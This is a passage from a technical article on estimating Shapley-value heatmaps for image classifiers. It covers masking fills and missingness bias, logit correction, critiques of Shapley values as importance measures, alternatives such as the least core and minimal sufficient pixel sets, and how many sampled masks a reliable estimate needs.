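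Layer masking also reduces a classifier's reliance on the shape of the hole, which training on masked images may not fix. A hole in the shape of sunglasses can lead a classifier to predict "sunglasses" even after the sunglasses are gone. To measure this, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered objects with masks that followed their outlines, then cut each mask into quarters and rearranged the quarters. ResNet-50 relied least on the outline with layer masking. A version trained on images with grey patches coped well with large grey areas but still used the outline for some classes. Superpixels often follow outlines too, so hiding one may leave part of its evidence in the image and make its score too low.

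Layer masking keeps the network from reacting to black squares. But like untrained attention masking, it does not train the network to predict the conditional average, so the resulting probabilities may not be the right ones given only the visible pixels.

### Correcting the logits

The lightest of these methods is the linear adjustment of the logits by Sridhar and colleagues, who call it MCal and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. For m classes, it multiplies the logits z by an m-by-m matrix W and adds a constant b to each class:

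$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

MCal chooses W and b to minimise

$$\mathbb E_{(x,x')}\Bigl[\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\bigl(R(f(x')),\,\mathrm{Class}(f(x))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where x′ is a masked copy of the image x, and Class(f(x)) is the class that the original model predicts for the full image. Cross-entropy is a standard penalty that is large when the corrected output gives the target class a low probability. The problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

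MCal is trained on the predicted class, while the transformer surrogate is trained on the full set of probabilities. If the classifier gives "tumour" a probability of 0.6 for one scan and 0.99 for another, MCal treats both as "tumour". At best, MCal estimates how likely the classifier is to choose a class when given the whole image, which can differ from the average probability in the conditional value function.

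Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets: three of images (brain scans, chest X-rays and breast-tissue slides), two of exam questions and three of tabular patient data. For the images, they used a vision transformer and measured missingness bias as the KL divergence between the predicted-class frequencies on masked and on full images. A divergence of zero means that masking leaves the frequencies unchanged.

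| Images | No correction | Average-colour fill | Attention masking | Retraining | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.150 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.154 | 0.0219 | 0.0043 |

MCal removed more than 90 percent of the measured bias in each case, though retraining did better on the brain scans. These results use a separate MCal correction for each proportion of hidden patches. With a single correction for all proportions, MCal usually did worse than retraining. Attention masking without fine-tuning hardly helped, which agrees with the transformer experiments above.

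A low bias on this measure doesn't prove that v(S) is right. When almost all the pixels are hidden, the best guess is often the most common class, so even an ideal predictor would change how often it predicts each class.

The evidence that MCal improves SHAP's rankings is thin. Sridhar and colleagues report an improvement only for the brain scans, in a bar chart without printed values. Their test masked all but the five or ten top-ranked patches. MCal helps the model handle such images, so the model might have kept more of its confidence with MCal even if the ranking had not changed.

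The SHAP test also used the single correction, which was fitted on images where each patch had a 50 percent chance of being hidden. On a 196-patch grid, nearly all masks made this way hide close to half the image. Only about 19 percent of Kernel SHAP's masks on that grid hide between a quarter and three-quarters of the image, so separate corrections would suit Kernel SHAP better.

MCal's W and b contain only 20 numbers for the four classes of brain scan, but would contain 1,001,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Sridhar and colleagues warn that the correction may overfit with that many. They suggest changing each logit separately, which needs only 2,000 numbers but can't move probability from "crossword puzzle" back to "flatworm" as flexibly. They did not test MCal on everyday photographs.

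In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner found that models systematically give unreliable probabilities for the altered inputs that explanation methods use. Their work concerns the model's confidence, while MCal is mainly meant to correct a drift towards particular classes.

### Two pixels that always match

The main objection to the conditional fill would remain even if someone could compute the fill perfectly. Suppose two pixels always have the same colour, both white (1) in half of all images and both black (0) in the other half. A model outputs the value of the first pixel and ignores the second. Both pixels are white in the image being explained, so the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two pixels.

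With a conditional fill, either pixel reveals the colour of the other, so v rises from 0.5 to 1 as soon as one of them is visible. The pixel added earlier gets the whole increase of 0.5. Each pixel is added earlier in half the orders, so each gets 0.25, even though the model never uses the second pixel. With a marginal fill, the first pixel gets 0.5 and the second gets 0.

Two other models behave identically on every image that can occur. One uses only the second pixel, and the other averages the two.

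| Model uses | Marginal fill | Conditional fill |
|---|---|---|
| First pixel only | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Second pixel only | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Average of both | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Critics of the conditional fill see the last column as a failure because it doesn't show which pixel the model uses. Suppose a photograph classifier recognises wolves by their ears alone, but most wolves in the data stand in snow. Revealing the snow makes a wolf more likely, so the snow gets credit, and someone looking for faults could wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the background.

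Defenders consider the same column correct. The three models differ only on images with one white and one black pixel, which never occur. Frye and colleagues write that conditional scores describe dependence on "the information content of each feature". We can work out the output from either pixel alone, so the two deserve equal credit if the question is what we can learn from the image.

Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to suppress the effect of the "sex" entry. The new network's predictions matched the original's for 98.5 percent of people. The marginal fill gave sex a score of zero in the new network, while the conditional fill gave similar scores for both networks. Anyone who relied on the marginal scores might have concluded that the bias was gone. But the conditional score can't prove bias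 either, because if men and women in the data work different hours, the conditional fill will give sex some credit in any model that uses working hours.

Their other example concerns errors in the marginal scores. They made up records of 20 numbers. In nearly every record, the numbers were all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the rare outliers, the first five numbers were close to the opposite value from the rest. A model detected the outliers perfectly, and a correct explanation should give those five numbers the highest scores. The marginal fill failed to do so in a quarter of cases when the data had little noise and in two-thirds when it had the most. It pastes parts of a "0" record into a "1" record, which creates the mismatch that defines an outlier. The conditional fill made far fewer errors, but here Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the data, which nobody does for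 photographs.

The defence is weaker when the data may change. A classifier that uses the wolf and one that uses the snow could agree on every training image and disagree about a wolf on grass. If wolves and snow always occur together in the data, the two classifiers' conditional heatmaps will be identical, so the user can't tell from them which classifier will fail.

For a perfect classifier, the conditional value function is the probability of the class given the visible pixels. Every perfect classifier therefore gets the same heatmap, which shows where the photograph contains evidence for the class. That is useful to a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan indicates a tumour. The marginal fill is better for finding out whether this particular network uses the snow, because that requires changing the snow and seeing what happens.

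### Whether it is still the same model

Balasubramanian and Feizi also object to retraining because the retrained model "is not the original model and only a surrogate". How much this matters depends on what the new model learns to predict. A network retrained on the correct labels may no longer make the mistake that the user wanted to explain. If the original classifies a husky as a wolf, the retrained one may classify it correctly, and a heatmap for its "wolf" output would then explain a different decision.

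Frye and colleagues and Covert and colleagues instead train their surrogates on the original model's outputs, including its mistakes. There would therefore be no objection to a perfect surrogate, because the average it computes is a property of the original model and the data. Real surrogates make errors on masked images, and these are hard to detect because the true averages are unknown. They may also be least accurate for unusual photographs, which are often the ones people want explained.

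MCal does not change the network's weights, but Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that it "fundamentally alters" the classifier. They found that accuracy on full images stayed about the same. Equally accurate models can still give different probabilities for the same image, so users should compare the original and corrected outputs for the photograph they want to explain.

If the two models give different outputs for the full image, the user can keep the original model's output as v(all) and take the other values from the new model. In a regression with all the masks, this changes every player's score by the same amount, the difference between the two outputs divided by M. The ranking stays the same, and the scores add up to the original model's output minus v(none). The new model's errors on the masked images remain, and its outputs on those images determine how the scores differ between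 players.

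## The case against Shapley values as a measure of importance

People who debate which fill to use assume that once v(S) is right, the Shapley value is a good way to reduce it to one number per player. Some critics argue instead that averaging a pixel's effect over all masks discards much of what people want from a heatmap, and that neither a better fill nor more masks can recover it.

### Every value function has a cost

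Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues make the broadest version of this case in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They begin with the choice between marginal and conditional fills, which they call a "catch-22".

A marginal fill makes the scores depend on how the model treats inputs unlike any in its training data. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate illegally on real records but behave differently on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanations look fair. The same attack might work with an image classifier that could recognise the collages a marginal fill creates.

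With a conditional fill, the scores depend on how the user divides the input into players, even if the model and the image stay the same. In the dog photograph from the first section, without its grass, the head gets 0.45 and the body 0.35. If the body is split into two halves, each of which reveals everything about the other, either half is worth as much as the whole body. The head then comes before all of the body in a third of the orders instead of half. Its score rises to 0.5, and the halves get 0.15 each, or 0.3 together.

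### Two models with the same heatmap

The other half of the argument, which applies to every fill, is that an additive score can't show whether regions work together or can replace each other. If one model recognises a dog only when it sees both the head and the body, and another needs just one of them, Shapley values split the credit equally between the head and the body in both models.

| | Needs both | Needs either |
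|---|---|---|
| Output for the fill | 0 | 0 |
| Output for the head alone | 0 | 1 |
| Output for the body alone | 0 | 1 |
| Output for both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of the head** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| **Shapley value of the body** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

The two heatmaps are identical and exact, but hiding the dog's head behind a fence stops only one of the models from recognising the dog. With two regions, the scores depend only on their total and on the difference between the model's outputs for each region alone, and both are the same for these models. More information is lost with more regions, since ten regions have 1,024 outputs but only ten scores.

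Kumar and colleagues give a similar example with a model that multiplies its inputs. If the inputs are independent and average zero, v(S) is zero until every input is visible, so every input gets the same score. Two pixels with values of 0.1 and 10 would each get 0.5, but in a linear model a larger weight gives a larger score. Kumar and colleagues trace this difference to the additivity axiom, which game theorists have called "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms.

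Users also can't tell from a score what to change. In another of their examples, the output is 2 − (x − 1)², and the average output is 0. An input of x = 1 gives the maximum output, 2, so its score is +2. Anyone who increases x because the score is positive will lower the output. They also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP results and trusted them too much, and another that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

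### A pixel that settles the output but scores zero

Huang and Marques-Silva started a separate line of criticism, based on logic, with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a set of features sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. They showed that exact Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score or a relevant feature a score of zero, and that both can happen in the same explanation.

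*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example with two features, which we can treat as pixels A and B. Each pixel is either on or off, and both are on in the image to be explained.

| Pixel A | Pixel B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | −0.5 |
| off | on | 1.5 |
| on | off | 1 |
| on | on | 1 |

Once pixel A is on, the output is 1 whatever the value of pixel B, so A is relevant and B is not. Hidden pixels take every combination of values equally often. The average output is 0.75 with both pixels hidden, 1 with only A visible, 1.25 with only B visible and 1 with both visible. Each pixel's score is the average of what it adds when revealed first and when revealed second. A adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so it scores zero. B adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it scores 0.25 even though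 it is irrelevant.

There is no sampling noise here, and the marginal and conditional fills agree because the pixels are independent. A fixed fill with both pixels off assigns 0.5 to A and 1 to B, so it doesn't help either.

The example depends on treating 1 and 1.5 as different results. If the user only wants to know whether the output is above 0.5, either pixel is enough, and B becomes relevant. But the problem also occurs in models whose only outputs are 0 and 1. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree with four features in which the only irrelevant one has the largest absolute score. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that such functions exist for every number of features from four up.

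These are existence proofs, so they don't show how often the problem affects trained image classifiers. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which has a similar proof, leaves the distribution of such functions to future research.

Another objection is that "relevant" has other definitions. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that a feature irrelevant under this definition stays irrelevant if only the smallest sufficient sets count. But under both definitions, a set is sufficient only if it guarantees the prediction for every possible value of the other features. For a photograph, those values include noise and deliberately misleading patterns, so a sufficient set might have to contain most of the image.

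### The critics' own repair

Létoffé and colleagues now attribute the failures to the value function rather than to the Shapley value itself. They propose a new value function, in which v(S) is 1 if the players in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. With this function, A gets 1 and B gets 0 in the example. Their counterexamples are therefore evidence against using the average output as v(S), not against averaging over orders. The new definition doesn't help with the two dog models, though, because it leaves their value functions, and so their scores, the same.

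They also tested a simpler change, which runs SHAP on a model that outputs 1 when the original prediction is unchanged and 0 when it isn't. They explained all 112 possible inputs of six small decision trees. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified version never did, although in theory it still can.

For larger models, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs. The paper compares this method with one of SHAP's other estimators on 20 handwritten digits, and the two methods' top five pixels hardly overlapped. This is weak evidence that either ranking is wrong, because two heatmaps can highlight the same stroke and still have different top fives out of 784 pixels.

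### The least core

*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) replaces the average with a different way of dividing the total. The paper focuses on "contextual distractors", regions that lower the class's logit when added to an otherwise complete photograph. Such a region may still raise the logit when little else is visible, and can therefore get a high Shapley value.

Their alternative, the least core, comes from game theory. The scores must still add up to the total, but every set of players must also receive at least what it achieves alone, or fall short by as little as possible. With v measured as the rise above the output for the fill, the scores x solve

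$$\min_{x,\;\varepsilon\ge0}\ \varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in N}x_i=v(N),\qquad\sum_{i\in S}x_i\ge v(S)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every }S$$

In the original dog photograph, the head and body together raise the output by 0.8, which is the total, so the least core must give them all of it. The grass gets exactly zero, compared with a Shapley value of 0.017. The head and grass together raise the output by 0.4 and the body alone raises it by 0.2, so the head can get anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The least core often allows a range like this, and the user needs another rule to pick one value.

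The same reasoning limits the score of a distractor D. The rest of the photograph must receive at least what it achieves without D, less ε, so

$$\sum_{i\in D}x_i\;\le\;v(N)-v(N\setminus D)+\varepsilon$$

If D lowers the logit of the full photograph by 2, its score is at most −2 + ε.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on dogs, cats and birds, with a red marker on every dog photograph and on 30 percent of the cat photographs. For each classifier, they chose 100 cat photographs in which the marker raised the "cat" logit when the visible patches gave little evidence of a cat and lowered it when the patches gave a lot of evidence. They also looked for natural distractors in ImageNet photographs and found 354 for ResNet-50 and 108 for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The table gives average scores in logits, per patch for the marker and per region for the ImageNet photographs.

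| | Shapley | Least core |
|---|---|---|
| Marker, ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Marker, ViT-B/16 | 0.419 | −0.221 |
| Natural distractor, ResNet-50 | 2.338 | 1.262 |
| Natural distractor, ViT-B/16 | 2.177 | 1.645 |
| Control region, ResNet-50 | 0.614 | 0.838 |
| Control region, ViT-B/16 | 1.810 | 1.959 |

The Shapley value was higher than the least core value for more than 80 percent of the natural distractors. One was the fire in a photograph of a stove. When much of the stove was already visible, adding the fire lowered the "stove" logit from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley value was 3.60, and its least core value was 0.85.

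The natural distractors still get clearly positive scores on average, so the least core reduces their credit without marking them as harmful. This may be partly due to how the software samples masks. The mask that hides only the distractor limits the distractor's score, but the experiments enforced the constraints for random masks that showed each patch with probability one half. With the 64 patches of the marker test, nearly all such masks show between 20 and 44 patches. Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can make harmful features harder to identify.

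Mask size also explains some of the gap between the methods. The Banzhaf value, another average from game theory, gives every mask equal weight and so mostly uses images that are about half covered. For ResNet-50 it gave the marker 0.076, much closer to the least core's 0.041 than to the Shapley value's 0.220. For the transformer it gave 0.355, so the choice between an average and the least core mattered more there.

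Like Kernel SHAP, the least core needs a fill, because its constraints use the same v(S). For the natural photographs, the fill was ImageNet's average colour, so colour blindness and missingness bias can affect both columns of the table.

### The smallest set of pixels that is enough

Another alternative is to find a set of pixels that is enough to keep the label, instead of dividing credit. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a minimal set of original pixels that gives the same top class when a masking value replaces all the others. Minimal means that no smaller set within it would give that class.

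The definition comes from Joseph Halpern's account of actual causes. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if both happened, changing the event would have changed the outcome (perhaps with some other facts held fixed), and changing only part of the event would not have. When a photograph of a ladybird is fully covered, the classifier no longer labels it "ladybird". If uncovering a minimal set of pixels restores the label, then covering those pixels was an actual cause of its loss.

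Each pixel also gets a degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. Responsibility differs between the two dog models. The model that needs both regions has one explanation of size two, so each region's responsibility is 1/2. The model that needs either region has two explanations of size one, so each region's responsibility is 1.

Finding exact explanations is intractable, so the software, ReX, approximates them. It splits the image into four random rectangles, tests their combinations and subdivides those that keep the label. It repeats this from 20 random starting splits, averages the results into a map, then adds pixels in order of rank until the model gives the original label again. The final set of pixels is always sufficient for the label but may not be minimal. On ImageNet photographs, the set covered an average of 3.3 percent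 of the image for ResNet-50 and 16.9 percent for a vision transformer.

A photograph can have several such sets. Chockler and colleagues found four in one picture of a starfish, each sufficient on its own. A user who sees only one could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the others.

This method depends heavily on the fill. If the model gives the right label to the fill alone, the explanation is the empty set. Otherwise the test image may be 97 percent fill, and we have seen that ResNet-50's predictions can become unreliable when only a quarter of an image is black. A set that is enough against one colour may not be enough against another, or in a real scene. The definition is less strict than the guarantee Huang and Marques-Silva require, which makes it practical for images but ties each answer to one fill.

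Chockler and colleagues also compared ReX with Kernel SHAP, using Captum's version with its default of 25 masks. Kernel SHAP's top-ranked pixels had to cover 67 percent of the image before the label returned, and the researchers concluded that image explanation may not be "a natural fit" for the method. However, the classifier's average confidence was almost the same whether they added pixels in Kernel SHAP's order or removed them in that order, as one would expect from a random ranking. The results therefore reflect the default settings more than Shapley values themselves.

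### What defenders reply

Defenders of Shapley values can point out that no other scores satisfy the same axioms. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves this again from local accuracy, missingness and consistency, without assuming additivity, so rejecting additivity alone doesn't defeat the argument. But the proof only shows which scores to use if each player must have a single number, and the two dog models show that a single number can be too little.

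The natural remedy is to report interactions as well. The interaction between the head and the body is what they add together beyond the sum of what each adds alone. It is +1 for the model that needs both regions and −1 for the model that needs either, so one extra number distinguishes the two models. But larger images can have too many interactions to report easily. Fifty superpixels have 1,225 pairs and a 784-pixel digit has 306,936, before counting larger groups. Nagarajan and colleagues also object that interaction methods still average over contexts, so they could still miss a distractor's harmful effect in the full photograph.

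Defenders can also reply that Shapley values serve a different purpose, which is to explain why the output differs from the average. Kumar and colleagues mention this reading. In the example with pixels A and B, the output is 1 and the average is 0.75. Turning B on raises the average output to 1.25, so there is some reason to attribute the difference to B, while A raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others. A score of zero is a fair average of A's effects, but it is useless to someone who wants to know which pixel would change the result.

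One of the critics' examples partly supports the defenders. Kumar and colleagues describe beetles that grow long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if they have at least one of two mutations. People prefer to name the temperature as the cause, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, which ranks them in the same order. These values don't show that the temperature is necessary, but a user can check that by removing it, which for a region of a photograph takes one extra mask.

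## How many random masks are enough

After choosing a fill and accepting the Shapley value, the user still has to estimate it. Noise in the heatmap can come from the random masks and from a random choice of background images. To measure the noise from the masks, the user can keep the background images and change the random seed for the masks. Hentschel kept the masks and redrew the background images with small digits, which measures the noise from the background. If the fill is fixed, or the background set is chosen on purpose, only the masks add noise.

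A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would reach with unlimited sampling. The squares of independent standard errors add, so if the masks contribute 0.004 to a pixel's error and the background images 0.003, the total is 0.005. Using four times as many masks lowers the total to 0.0036, but adding masks can never bring it below 0.003.

### Fewer masks than scores

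A digit with 784 pixels needs at least 783 masks that each add new information, because the scores have a fixed total. A repeated mask adds none. A mask's exact opposite doesn't help to separate the pixels' scores either, because the fixed total already links the sum of the visible pixels' scores to the sum of the hidden pixels' scores. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) state in *Shapley Values* that the scores have a unique solution only if the matrix of sampled masks has rank M − 1, where M is the number of pixels.

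Just above this minimum, the scores are unique but nearly useless. In an ordinary regression with random inputs, the variance falls roughly as 1/(n − M), where n is the number of masks, so the first few hundred extra masks reduce it a lot. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, show the effect on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 49 regions. They compared regression scores with those of RISE, which skips the regression and scores each region by the model's average output over the masks that show it. To grade a heatmap, they hid the image's pixels in two separate runs, lowest-ranked first and then highest-ranked first, and subtracted the model's average confidence in the second run from that in the first. A random heatmap should score about zero.

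| Random masks | SHAP regression | RISE average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 400 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 | 24.0 | 25.6 |

With 50 masks, the regression had to determine 49 scores and a starting value, and it did much worse than simple averaging. With 400 masks the difference nearly disappeared, and more masks helped only a little. The scores could still be inaccurate at 400 masks, because the test uses only the order of the pixels, in ten coarse steps. Pihlgren and Främling also hid each region with a probability of one half and left out Kernel SHAP's two constraints, so their figures are only a rough guide to the standard method. When they listed masks from the smallest and largest groups inward, which is closer to what shap does, the regression scored 13.3, 17.3 and 18.8.

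### Half the error takes four times the masks

Sampling noise comes from interactions between the players in the model. If the output is a sum of separate contributions from the players, any sample of masks that determines a unique set of scores gives the exact scores, as Mayer and Wüthrich note. Otherwise, the error of the additive prediction varies from mask to mask, so the scores depend on which masks are sampled.

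For large samples, Mayer and Wüthrich prove that the errors follow a normal distribution:

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\phi-\phi)\;\to\;\mathcal N\bigl(0,\;\mathcal J^{-1}\mathcal I\,\mathcal J^{-1}\bigr)$$

The matrix 𝒥 depends only on how the software draws masks, and ℐ also depends on the size of the misses. Neither depends on n, so the variance falls as 1/n and the standard error as 1/√n, the same rate as for background images. Covert and Lee conjectured this rate in 2021. Mayer and Wüthrich checked the formula on a game with four players, repeating the estimate 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes. The formula predicted the spread well even at the smallest size, 256 masks.

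Whether an error is small depends on the score. If a digit's scores add up to 0.9, the average over 784 pixels is about 0.001. For comparison, take an artificial classifier that outputs 0 when fewer than half the players are visible and 0.9 otherwise. All players have the same Shapley value, 0.9/M, and any differences in the heatmap are noise. The formula then reduces to

$$\text{standard error}\approx\sqrt{\frac{0.0675\,c}{n}},\qquad c=2\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{M-1}\right)$$

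where 0.0675 is the squared miss, averaged evenly over all mask sizes. The table uses shap's default number of masks and assumes independent draws.

| Players | Default masks | True score | Standard error | Masks for an error of a tenth of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,148 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 190,000 |
| 196 | 2,440 | 0.0046 | 0.018 | 3.7 million |
| 784 | 3,616 | 0.0011 | 0.016 | 74 million |
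| 50,176 | 102,400 | 0.000018 | 0.004 | 480 billion |

For the digit, the noise in each pixel is about 14 times the score. The real error would be even larger in the last two rows, where there are few masks per player and the 1/n rule underestimates it.

This classifier is a hard case because its output depends entirely on a joint effect of all the players. Real heatmaps also concentrate their scores on fewer pixels. If 100 stroke pixels shared the 0.9, each would score 0.009, and far fewer masks would be needed to separate them from the empty background. But a standard error of 0.016 would still hide most of the digit, and the 50,000 masks that Lundberg and Lee used would reduce it only to 0.0044.

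Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, observed the same rate on photographs. Their method, an adaptation of RISE, explains why a network places two images close together or far apart. For an image of a bee compared with one of a fly, they made maps with different random seeds and measured the standard deviation of each pixel's score between maps. The average standard deviation was 0.139 with 100 masks, 0.064 with 500 and 0.031 with 2,000. From 0.139, the square-root rule predicts 0.062 with 500 masks and 0.031 with 2,000. Two other pairs of images gave almost the same numbers. Meijer and Bos also found that dividing the image more finely made the maps noisier, and that using more masks could compensate.

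### Almost all of the error is variance

More masks reduce scatter, but they would help less if the estimates were also consistently too high or too low. Covert and Lee checked for this by estimating the scores for one prediction from census data 250 times. Nearly all of the squared error was variance (the scatter of the estimates around their average) rather than bias (the squared distance from that average to the true scores).

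Kernel SHAP also has an unbiased version. The standard version calculates from the sample how often each pair of players is visible together. The unbiased version uses the exact long-run frequencies instead, which made its estimates much noisier. With 256 masks, the unbiased version's variance averaged 0.0208 over 100 census predictions, compared with 0.0007 for the standard version, whose bias was zero to four decimal places. Across four datasets, the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many masks for the same accuracy.

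The additive case helps to explain why. The standard version uses the same sampled masks on both sides of its equations, so if too many masks happen to show one player, the excess affects both sides and cancels out. If one side uses the exact frequencies instead, the excess affects only the other side and doesn't cancel.

Mayer and Wüthrich show that the standard version can't strictly be called unbiased. Any random sample has some chance, however tiny, of containing too few different masks to determine the scores, so their average over all samples isn't defined. This has no practical importance for a user with several thousand masks and 50 regions.

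### Knowing when to stop

Kernel SHAP does not normally report a standard error. Covert and Lee obtain one without extra model runs by dividing the masks into batches, solving the regression for each batch and measuring how much the scores vary. If each batch has m of the n masks, the variance of a score from the full run is about m/n times its variance between batches. For example, if a run with 50 superpixels uses 20,000 masks in 40 batches of 500, and one region's score has a standard deviation of 0.02 between batches, the score's standard error for the full run is about 0.02/√40, or 0.003. Its 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.006 either side of the estimate.

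Each batch needs many more masks than there are players. The default run for a digit makes at most four batches of 904 masks. That is too few masks per batch to solve the regression well, and too few batches to measure reliably how noisy the pixel heatmap is.

With standard errors s in hand, Covert and Lee stop the run when the largest is a small fraction t of the range of the scores:

$$\max_i s_i \;<\; t\,\bigl(\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i\bigr)$$

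They suggest t = 0.01, or 1 percent. The 1/n rule also gives a forecast. If the ratio of the largest standard error to the range is r after n masks, the run will need about

$$\hat N=n\left(\frac{r}{t}\right)^2$$

masks in total. A ratio of 10 percent after 2,000 masks means that reaching 1 percent will take about 200,000. In Covert and Lee's tests, the forecasts started somewhat high and settled close to the true number as the run continued. *SIM-Shapley* (2025), which describes a faster estimator, uses the same kind of stopping rule.

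Noise alone is unlikely to satisfy the rule. If all 784 scores were pure noise of equal size, their range would be about six standard errors, and the ratio would stay near 16 percent. But when a run meets the rule, its scores for weak pixels are still less reliable than those for strong ones. If a digit's scores have a range of 0.05, the run can stop with a standard error of 0.0005. A pixel with the average score of 0.0011 would then have an interval from about 0.0001 to 0.0021. This precision is enough to find the strongest strokes but not to rank the fainter pixels.

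All of Covert and Lee's experiments used tabular data: census incomes, bank marketing, credit risk, and 100 gene measurements from breast-cancer patients. The mathematics also applies to images, but the numbers of masks from these experiments do not.

### What photographs have needed

A year later, Covert and colleagues applied the rule to 100 photographs, each divided into 196 patches, while testing a transformer trained to output Shapley values directly. They had to loosen t to 0.1. Even with this looser threshold and each mask paired with its opposite to reduce noise, Kernel SHAP needed 300,000 to 1.2 million model runs per photograph, which took 30 minutes to two hours. If the 1/n rule holds, the original t of 0.01 would take a hundred times as long, or two to eight days per heatmap.

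Matching the trained transformer's accuracy was a less demanding target. The transformer's scores had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the converged ones, and Kernel SHAP needed about 120,000 runs to reach that, or 40,000 with paired masks. At a correlation of 0.8, the noise is three-quarters as large as the real differences between patches. By the 1/n rule, shap's default of 2,440 masks would give a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.3. This is an extrapolation from one classifier and one dataset, but it suggests that a default heatmap with 196 patches is mostly noise.

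People with many images to explain can use fewer masks per image by training a model to predict the heatmaps. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on noisy Kernel SHAP heatmaps, one per photograph. The noise differs between photographs, so it largely averages out in training, whereas the network would learn a consistent bias. The network's predictions were about as accurate as Kernel SHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 masks, although the training heatmaps used roughly a tenth as many. For collections of 250 to 10,000 images, the network also had a lower error than Kernel SHAP with the default 2,440 masks per image, given the same total computation. With a single photograph there are no other heatmaps to average over, so reducing the noise takes more masks.

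The other option is to use far fewer players. The image benchmark in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* divides each photograph into a grid of 16 regions and allows up to 20,000 masks. Sixteen regions have 65,536 possible masks, so with a fixed fill, computing the exact Shapley values takes fewer model runs than shap uses by default for a photograph with one player per pixel.

### One background image per mask

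Using a background set multiplies all these model runs by the number of images in the set. With 100 images and the default number of masks, a heatmap takes 361,600 model runs for a digit and 10.24 million for a 224-by-224 photograph with one player per pixel. At the speed of the patch experiments, about 170 runs a second, the photograph's heatmap would take 17 hours. Halving the mask noise would increase that to nearly three days.

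Most of these runs measure v(S) more precisely than necessary. The regression averages over thousands of masks anyway, so it can tolerate a noisy value for each one. Covert and Lee make use of this in an estimator for games whose values are random. Applied to a marginal fill, it draws one background image for each mask instead of using them all. The average b̂ in the Kernel SHAP solution becomes

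$$\tilde b=\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n} z_m\Bigl[f\bigl(x_{S_m},\,b^{(k_m)}_{\bar S_m}\bigr)-v(\varnothing)\Bigr]$$

where k_m is the background image drawn for mask m. The rest of the solution stays the same. The software still calculates v(∅) from the whole background set, which takes one run per image and serves for every photograph the user explains. As the number of masks grows, the scores approach those for the full background set.

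To compare the two ways of spending a budget of B runs, let σ² be the typical squared miss of the additive fit and τ² the variance of the output between background images under the same mask. With K background images per mask, the budget covers B/K masks, and the variance of a score is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{K\sigma^2}{B}\ \text{ using all }K\text{ images},\qquad \frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2}{B}\ \text{ using one}$$

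Suppose σ is 0.1, τ is 0.3 and K is 100. The numerators are then 1.0 and 0.1, so drawing one image per mask cuts the variance to a tenth and the standard error to about a third. The usual method would have the lower variance only if the output's variation between backgrounds (τ) were at least about ten times the additive fit's error (σ).

Covert and Lee tested the estimator on SAGE and Shapley Effects, two methods that explain a whole model and in which the random element is a data record. The usual approach, averaging over the dataset for every mask, was too slow to finish. Their estimator was much faster, and with paired masks it converged on both datasets. They did not test it on image heatmaps.

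Drawing one image per mask also lets the user sample from the entire training set instead of a subset of 100, which removes the noise from choosing the subset. But it doesn't work with shap's log-odds option, which needs the average probability for each mask, and it doesn't produce the separate heatmaps for each background image that Merrick and Taly recommend checking.

### More masks do not correct the fill

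A simple check on any heatmap is to run the method several times with new masks and compare the rankings. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME, does this with Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For R runs, it averages the correlation over all pairs:

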